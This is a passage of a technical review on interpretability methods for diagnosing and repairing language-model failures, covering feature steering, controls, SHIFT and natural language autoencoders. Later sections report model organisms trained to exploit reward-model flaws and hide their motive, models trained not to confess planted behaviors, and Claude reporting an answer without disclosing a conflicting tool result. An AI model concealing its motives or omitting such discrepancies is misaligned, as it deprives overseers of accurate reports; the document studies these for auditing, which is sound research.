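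Ferrando and colleagues also checked the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of songs with the feature active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The first row gives a rough rate of false recognition, though some of the titles may match older songs. In Gemma 2 2B, it was much more common for neither feature to respond, which happened for at least 41% of the songs. These cases are harmless if the model declines by default, but if it needs an active "unknown" feature to decline, it is likely to invent something. Comparing the model's answers for these songs with its answers for the others would help decide between the two accounts.

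*Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a later test posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used transcoders and prompts in several languages. It found shared recognition features spread over layers 4 to 10, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had found the clearest ones around layer 9. When prompted in Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering the recognition features still worked. This supports the explanation of the Karpathy error by showing that a model can treat a name as familiar and still have the wrong fact about it.

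Signals other than name recognition can also predict a wrong answer. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to undisclosed information, as in "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Its strength just before the reply separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. They did not test whether changing the feature prevents the errors.

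### Graph-wide statistics and named features

The "known answer" features suggest a specific change for a specific prompt. Graph-wide statistics describe hundreds of failures at once but are much harder to interpret. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. The model received the passages with each question. Its graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central token. Right answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers drew more on the early ones.

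Guo and colleagues interpret this as deep reasoning in one case and superficial matching in the other. But an easy question may produce both a right answer and a tidier graph. The lengths of the passages and the written reasoning also affect the number of nodes and how they connect, so it would be better to compare right and wrong answers of similar length to the same kind of question. The paper also interprets one pattern inconsistently. It defines the pattern as two nodes feeding into a third, which would mean that information merges, but later describes it as information spreading out to several nodes.

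*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* found that the shape of the graph mattered least. Removing the statistics about connections and paths lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics about the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.883. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote in Python, Java and C++. The total number of active features differed between right and wrong lines by a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The "keys" feature in the GPT-2 audit had a much larger *d* of 2.93, but it was not shown to cause anything.

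Statistics can still guide a repair. Guo and colleagues found that in failed runs the retrieved passages increasingly dominated the answer while the question's influence shrank. They report that strengthening the question's influence corrected some of the errors. This method works without naming any feature, but it can't identify which concept the model misunderstood. He and colleagues also report corrections from changing individual nodes in the graphs of faulty code.

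The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. Zhao and colleagues' dataset contains enough wrong steps for a proper trial. A researcher could choose a rule in advance, such as silencing the feature that contributes most to the first word of each flagged step, and apply it to several hundred such steps. Silencing a random feature with a similar contribution would show whether the choice of feature matters. Applying the rule to correct steps that the classifier flagged by mistake would show how many good answers it spoils.

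## How far interventions can confirm a diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues silenced one multiplication feature, and Llama's answer changed from 105 to the correct 147. A repair like this is the usual evidence for a diagnosis. The strength of this evidence depends on whether other edits would also have repaired the answer, and whether the edit breaks answers that were already right.

### What follows from a repair

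Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of removing a feature as

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the feature's strength and $m$ is whatever the researcher wants to measure, such as the probability of the right answer. The expression $\mathrm{do}(a = 0)$ means that the researcher sets the feature to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the effect is 0.5.

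An effect this large suggests that the feature contributed to the error on this prompt. It doesn't show whether the feature's label is accurate, because the label isn't used in the calculation. For example, Gemma's feature for the word "short" also carries the information that the word starts with S, so ablating the feature removes that information too. *From Correlation to Cause* points out that activation patching can similarly locate information without identifying its content.

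*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) lists three common problems with treating features as causes of behavior. Editing one feature may change several behaviors at once, the same edit may work on one prompt and fail on a similar one, and several features may each seem to control the same behavior. The paper also describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes this model choose the Spanish masculine "el" could be responding to doctors or to men. Sentences about female doctors or male teachers can show which, but more sentences like those in the training data can't.

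### What follows from a failed repair

If removing a concept doesn't fix the answer, the concept may be only a by-product of something else. That may be why ablating the "keys" feature in GPT-2 small fixed nothing. But the diagnosis could still be right if the edit was flawed.

Several features may cause the same error. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer whenever the total push toward it exceeds 2, and two features each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves a push of 3, so the error remains. A researcher who removes the features one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

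The edit may also be at the wrong layer or along a direction that the model doesn't use much. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extracted directions for facts such as "part of France" and "part of Germany". For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the first direction and added the second, and counted the edit as successful if Germany became more probable than France. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for groups of organisms identified the right group 80% of the time, but swapping them changed the model's prediction only 12% of the time. The model evidently has the information, so a failed edit along these directions would be weak evidence that a concept played no part in an error.

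### Repairs by disturbance

When a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any edit that changes its answer also corrects it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 such questions right, and an edit damages it so badly that it answers at random. On average, the edit corrects 10 of the 20 errors and breaks 40 of the 80 right answers. Someone who tested the edit only on the errors would report a 50% success rate. This matters in practice because, in the triage study, setting random concepts to zero corrected more missed hazards than setting the hazard concepts to zero did.

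Researchers can guard against this with two checks. They can substitute random directions of the same length to test whether the particular direction matters, and they can count the correct answers that the edit makes wrong to test whether it does more good than harm. When Sakata and colleagues ran the first check on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 56% to 0.14%. However, a random direction is very unlikely to change France to Germany specifically, so this check is easier to pass here than on a yes-or-no task.

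Random directions may also be too weak a control, because the model may hardly use them. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied Gemma 2 2B on four tasks that depend on patterns within the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. For each task, they selected the features that were active in at least 90% of the examples and removed them together at the last token. For comparison, they did the same removal with each of 20 sets of other features that were active about as often and as strongly.

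In one task, the prompt assigned labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model had to find a pair among distractors and give its label. Removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one the gap was small (95.7% against 98.3%). The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment could show only that removing features breaks answers. Confirming the diagnosis of a failure also requires testing whether intervening on the selected features repairs wrong answers more often than intervening on matched ones.

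### One feature, different effects

Hoang and colleagues then asked whether removing a feature does the same thing every time. For each prompt on which the feature was active, they recorded how its removal changed the scores of all possible next tokens, a list of numbers they call $\Delta$. One of their measures is the average similarity between these lists for a feature tested on $n$ prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

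If removing a "France" feature always lowers the score of "France" and changes little else, $C$ is close to 1. A feature that supports copying might lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If we consider only those two tokens, the score changes could be $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$, whose cosine is 0.

Stable effects were rare in all three types of SAE the researchers tested. Of the 239 features selected across the four tasks and three SAEs, only three had one consistent direction of effect. Another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The rest were diffuse or fit none of the patterns.

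We should expect this for copying features, since a useful one has to promote a different word each time. The results for facts are more surprising. Hoang and colleagues also examined features that help determine which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had some simpler structure, usually in several dimensions.

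The selection method probably makes these results look worse than they are. For one SAE, it picked 12,900 of about 65,000 features for this single attribute, and many of them may have little to do with countries. The researchers also used at most 64 prompts per feature and studied one layer of one model. Still, an edit's success on one prompt is weak evidence that it will work on another, so a study should report success rates over many prompts.

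### When a label predicts the wrong effect

A feature's label may also fail to predict what happens when someone changes the feature. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested this with a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added the feature's direction, multiplied by a coefficient, to the model's activations at every token. The activations had an average length of about 1,577, so a coefficient of 500 is a large change.

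| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model wrote fewer disclaimers and began to write about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Strengthening the feature should not reduce disclaimers if the feature simply produces them. But only 12 of the 96 replies avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for very short outputs and repeated words or characters flagged none of the replies, because the model was repeating whole phrases.

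A similar disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Weakening it with a coefficient of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies and left the text about as varied as before. Every reply also adopted a collective "we", up from 5.6%. The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the shift to "we", so I would call it incomplete rather than wrong.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found three features whose combined effect didn't show when each was suppressed alone. The disclaimer feature and two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder, point in nearly perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one of them in Qwen at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three produced the outline of a recipe filled with placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

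Three edits at once make a larger change than one, so the researchers compared edits that distorted the activations by about the same amount:

| Edit in Qwen | Outputs with placeholders |
|---|---|
| All three features suppressed | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, at twice the coefficient | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The particular features clearly affect the kind of damage, but they don't necessarily cause more of it than other features do. The five other sets produced short or looping text in 8.3% to 54.2% of outputs, against 4.2% for the original three. The placeholder check also looks for patterns like the one in the soup recipe, which other edits were unlikely to produce. The Gemma results avoid this problem because they are based on the general check for short or looping text. Strengthening three features together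 damaged 58.3% of outputs on unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same length damaged 1.7%.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Some features may be easier to edit cleanly than others. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which ones from the geometry of the SAE. For each feature, they found the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this coefficient with neighbor density, the average cosine between the feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbors. A negative correlation means that features with higher neighbor density tend to need less steering.

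| Model | Layer | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 98 | about 0 |

At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, steering often made the text incoherent, and the correlation was no longer significant. Even where the correlation was strongest, geometry helped rank the features but barely helped predict the coefficient itself. The refusal counts are also rough, because they come from a keyword search that found only 57.5% of the refusals an independent judge identified.

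Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that steering a crowded feature also moves activations along its neighbors' directions. In the larger Gemma model, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer. A crowded feature may therefore work well because its neighbors help, in which case a successful edit doesn't show that the feature itself caused the change in behavior. The researchers left side effects for future work.

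Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured them for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how closely a feature's effect on each prompt matches its average effect:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos\big(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta}\big)\right|$$

Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan predicted both from statistics available before steering, such as crowding and how often features are active together. Duan then tested the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest on new text.

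| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved significantly on both measures. Pythia improved only on stability, and Gemma and Llama improved only on collateral. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. In the two larger models, even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2, which fits the inconsistent effects that Hoang and colleagues found in Gemma.

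In GPT-2 small, crowded features tended to disturb more features in later layers. If the same is true of the models Khan and colleagues studied, the features that respond most readily to steering may be poor choices for testing a diagnosis. This is a guess, because neither study measured both properties in the same features.

### Repairing a fault with a known cause

Ordinary failures have no known cause to check a diagnosis against, but researchers can create a fault themselves so that they know its cause, as Marks and colleagues did to test a repair method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

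Researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

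To repair the classifier, the researchers estimated each SAE feature's effect on its predictions and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They read the texts that activated each one and looked at which words it promoted. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

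| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT with retraining did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, without labeled examples of male nurses or female professors. The repair lasts and works on groups missing from the training data, so it reaches the top rung of the ladder for diagnoses.

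Using human judgment to choose which features to remove also worked at least as well as using labels. When the researchers removed the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender in the balanced data, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen in a similar way gave an overall accuracy of 75.5%. The researchers did not report removing 55 of the 67 features at random, which would have shown how much the human judgments mattered.

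The method can be used without knowing the unwanted signal beforehand, but in this test the researchers had planted the signal and knew what to look for. Gender is also easy to recognize in a feature's top examples. A subtler shortcut, such as a hospital's writing style, could be much harder to spot.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic score. It divides the accuracy gained by removing features by the gain an ideal classifier would achieve. Marks and colleagues' results without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The automatic version uses a probe to choose the features, so it measures whether an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether a person could discover an unknown one. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the score is also based on only two datasets.

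### Recovering causes from simulated decisions

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues used the same collection of biographies to test whether a method can find causes without being given them in advance. They simulated answers to the question of whether a person earns a six-figure salary. The answer was likely to be yes for people in high-paid occupations and no for those in low-paid ones, and it depended on gender for people in between. The correct diagnosis is therefore that both occupation and gender affect the answers.

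The method compresses a model's activations into two numbers that predict the answer type. It also requires that, for some pairs of people with different answer types, only one of the two numbers differs. Without this requirement, each number could mix gender and occupation and still predict the answers well.

The researchers scored the results for disentanglement, which is 1 if each number represents only one cause. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.05 for a version that only had to predict the answers. For SAEs, they took the two features at each layer that best predicted the answers. These scored 0.49 at the best layer but 0.08 on average. Even when they used the true causes to choose the features, the best score was 0.76.

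The comparison favors the researchers' method, since they designed the simulated answers to meet its central assumption and trained it to predict those answers, which SAEs are not trained to do. More importantly, Llama only supplied the activations and made none of the salary decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover gender and occupation from activations, but not that it can find what caused a decision by Llama. The researchers also didn't use the recovered concepts to repair anything.

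### Planted faults in whole models

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to build models whose internal workings are known. One is to compile a simple program into a model's weights, so that the model follows the program exactly. The other is to train a model while forcing chosen parts to play chosen roles. A researcher could damage one step in such a model and check whether a diagnostic method finds the damage, though a compiled model may be much easier to interpret than one trained on ordinary text.

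*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) applies this idea to software faults. Its benchmark, DEFault-bench, plants faults in a model's components, rather than its concepts, during fine-tuning. A diagnostic tool then has to detect the fault and identify the affected component and the root cause. Scoring these steps separately would also suit concept failures, because a method may reliably detect an error without explaining it.

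*AuditBench* (2026) instead plants hidden behaviors in 56 language models, many of them also trained not to confess, and has an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Tools that worked well on their own often helped the agent less than expected. The agent did best with tools that examine only a model's outputs, especially ones that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that inspect a model's internals could also help. However, the agent's task is to discover what a model does, and inspecting internals may be more useful for explaining why.

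The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. AuditBench's models were easier to investigate when they had learned the behavior from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested activation steering, the Jacobian lens and two other methods on models with planted behaviors. The results depended strongly on the training method, even after controlling for how strongly each model showed the behavior. Training that was more realistic than simply adding the behavior at the end often made it harder to find.

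Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning. They recommend checking that a model keeps its general abilities and natural style, because otherwise an interpretability method may detect the side effects of training rather than the bias. Success on planted faults may therefore overstate how well a method would do on naturally arising faults.

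These tests also cover only some kinds of concept failure. SHIFT addresses an irrelevant concept that drives the answer. The small models trained on invented facts come closest to a planted timing problem, because the researchers controlled which facts the models had practiced in two-step questions. A fuller benchmark would include models in which a concept is absent, computed too late, or present but unused, and score whether a method can distinguish these failures.

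### A protocol for testing a diagnosis

A careful study of one kind of failure could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the test, write down the suspected concept, the layer and token to edit, the expected change and the result that would count against the diagnosis.

2. Choose the feature and the strength of the edit on half of the failures. Test on the other half, on questions the model already gets right and on unrelated tasks.

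3. If the edit uses an SAE or transcoder, compare it with a run that has the SAE or transcoder in place and no feature changed, as Hoang and colleagues did when they measured each feature's effect.

4. Try several strengths in both directions. If removing a concept repairs failures, adding it to successful runs should produce the same error. If removing one feature does nothing, remove the likely alternatives together before rejecting the diagnosis.

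5. Repeat the edit with at least 20 random directions of the same length and 20 sets of features with similar activity. If the real edit repairs 30% of failures and the controls repair 10%, a study needs about 60 failures per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

6. Count the repaired answers and the newly broken ones, and read a sample of the outputs. Automatic checks can miss damage, as they did with Qwen's repeated phrases.

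7. Compare the repair with simpler ones that don't depend on the diagnosis, such as rewording the prompt, moving a decision threshold or training on the same number of general examples.

8. Make the repair permanent and test it on new questions that played no part in the earlier steps, including some in a different format.

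## Case reports from laboratories and the repairs that followed

Developers who find a failure shortly before a release rarely have time for a full protocol with matched controls, so they publish case reports instead. These describe the failure, the cause suggested by an interpretability tool and sometimes what the developers did next. A case report can show that a diagnosis was useful once, but not how often the same tool found nothing or suggested the wrong cause, because developers seldom write up those attempts.

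### Describing an activation in words

An SAE turns an activation into a list of features, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that writes a description directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in the place where a token would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and computes an activation from them. Training makes the rebuilt activation resemble the original by reducing

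$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reasoning is that a description must contain much of an activation's information if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

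Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance of activations from $\bar h$ is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These formulas don't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. When they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the summaries also taught the verbalizer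 what plausible descriptions look like before it was trained to produce accurate ones.

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model began the line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit worked in about half the attempts.

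### Claude answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and almost never named other foreign languages.

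According to the descriptions, the model had inferred that the user was a non-native speaker whose real language was Russian. Since the prompt gave little reason to think so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from traces in the prompt and answer in it. They later found training data that matched this description.

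Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, states that this data caused the behavior. The paper's evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. The data existed and would explain the failure, but the researchers don't report training a model with and without it. They also don't report repeating the test they used on the rhyme, which here would mean changing "Russian" to "English" in the descriptions and checking whether the model then answered in English. The system card attributes the problem to earlier versions, which suggests that it stopped or became rarer, but other changes between versions could explain that.

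A simpler method might have found the same fault. A program that identifies the language of each prompt and response would flag every English prompt with a Russian response, and the failure itself is a reason to run that search. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford, mentions the general criticism that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply, in effect, that an investigator has to think of the right question first, and that the early, persistent mentions of Russian suggested one. This seems fair, but they didn't compare how long each method would have taken.

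Features can also help search the training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to look for accidental patterns in the fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open model. The search showed that the model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" in response to math prompts with a special format. This approach starts from the training texts and doesn't need a trace of any failed run.

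### A rigged calculator and a mislabeled triangle

In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic first investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user.

An attribution graph supported a more ordinary explanation. The model had already computed 491 while processing the problem. When it generated its reply, an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output was outweighed by an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier computation. The NLA descriptions did not mention deception until the model was giving the false report, which suggests that the model represented the discrepancy but hadn't planned it. Relying only on the labels of the active features would have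 led to the wrong diagnosis, as nearly happened with the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this case as an example to follow, in which descriptions suggest a hypothesis and a graph tests it. In the system card, the graph supplied the explanation, and the descriptions (attributed there to an "activation oracle") only supported the account of what happened afterward. Neither account includes the obvious intervention of suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reports 492.

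The same competition between an early answer and later evidence can lead a model to give a wrong answer after a correct calculation. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes derived one answer but kept writing another, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one transcript, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 cm², wrote that it kept typing 48, and finally answered 48. The reward label for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48.

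An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, and a description of a token in the problem included the words "the standard answer is 48". Together, these findings support the diagnosis that the model had memorized the wrong answer. But the researchers had suspected this before they used an NLA, and they could have found the bad reward without looking inside the model by checking the label against the correct solution.

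Correcting such labels is the obvious repair, but Anthropic doesn't report retraining the model with 24 as the answer. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports thrashing in about 0.01% of transcripts, a rate about 70% lower than for Opus 4.6. Better labels may have contributed to that drop, but the models differ in many other ways. In one of the newer examples, the model tries to type the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", an error that is less obviously explained by a wrong answer label.

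### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable.

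The reconstructor helps somewhat in spotting false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did. But the difference was too noisy to check individual claims, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training even as the reconstructions improved.

All of these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading, so they can't test a claim about the model's reasoning, such as that it takes the user for a Russian speaker. The verbalizer is also a full language model and can add its own guesses. In the wrong-language case, it may have started as a copy of a version of Claude that had already learned from the faulty data. If so, it might guess at a user's native language for the same reason Claude did. The descriptions matched the eventual language in all five transcripts, which makes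 pure invention unlikely. A linear probe for the language of the reply, applied to the same activations, would be a good independent check.

Even an accurate description may omit information needed for a diagnosis. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, an outside test, found that the descriptions can include something that influenced a model but don't show whether it changed the outcome.

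An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts of long transcripts to read, and they could easily choose the parts that fit what they already suspect.

### Auditors look for a planted motive

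Anthropic also ran a test in which it counted the failed attempts. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about a supposed Oxford study from invented documents. The study listed 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why it did so. An auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the odd behaviors were all attempts to exploit known flaws in reward models.

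Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Because at least 85% of attempts with the NLA still failed, a report on only one successful run would have made the method look much more reliable than it was.

This test also includes the comparison with plain data search that the wrong-language case lacks:

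| Data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Pretraining text, which contained the invented documents | No benefit, since search alone worked well |
| Pretraining text and all fine-tuning data | Success rose |

Auditors who could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Those who could search everything did worse, apparently because they assumed the cause was in the fine-tuning data and mostly looked there. An NLA seems most useful when the relevant data is unavailable or an investigator is searching the wrong part of it. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

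The researchers knew from earlier work at which layer this model represents the biases of reward models, and they trained the NLA there. A real investigation would lack that knowledge. NLAs trained at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, produced descriptions that included specific quirks but never reward models. The NLA also started as a copy of the target, as it would in a real audit, so its weights already contained the invented study. The verbalizer may have drawn the study from those weights rather than from the activations. An auditor wouldn't mind, but this makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions accurately reflect the activations. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would show how much the copied weights mattered.

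### Comparing good and bad replies to one prompt

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method OpenAI developed for models that sometimes answer a prompt well and sometimes badly. They tried it on two such models. One had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

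In earlier work, OpenAI had found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o with an SAE. That approach compared a model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and tested the features whose activity had changed most. It needs two closely related models, and a large change in activity doesn't make a feature a cause. The newer method needs only the faulty model. For a given reply, it estimates each feature's contribution as

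$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The loss is low when the model considers the reply likely, and $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes.

Suppose one more unit of a feature lowers the loss of a bad reply by 0.2, and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then $\delta$ is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, meaning that returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. If the same feature lowers the loss of a good reply by only 0.05 per unit, its $\delta$ there is 0.15, and the difference of 0.45 measures how much more it promoted the bad reply than the good one. A feature that could strongly promote the bad reply but is at its average level on this prompt scores zero.

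Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second, then took the 100 highest-scoring features for each model. As a separate test, they steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. These sets contained more features that could reduce or produce the bad behavior than sets of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a healthy one. They also showed the typical range of effects for random features, a control that most other cases lack.

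One feature ranked first for both models. It responds to heated political writing and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Strengthening it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Amplifying a feature that makes text this extreme might cause many kinds of bad behavior, so the steering results don't show that the two failures share a cause. Its first-place ranking before any steering is better evidence of a shared cause, although that ranking relies on a linear approximation.

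The steering ended with each reply, and the post reports no lasting repair. It also doesn't compare the method with a search of the training data. Such a search was unnecessary for the first model because the researchers already knew it had been trained on false health information.

### Chinese text in an English reply

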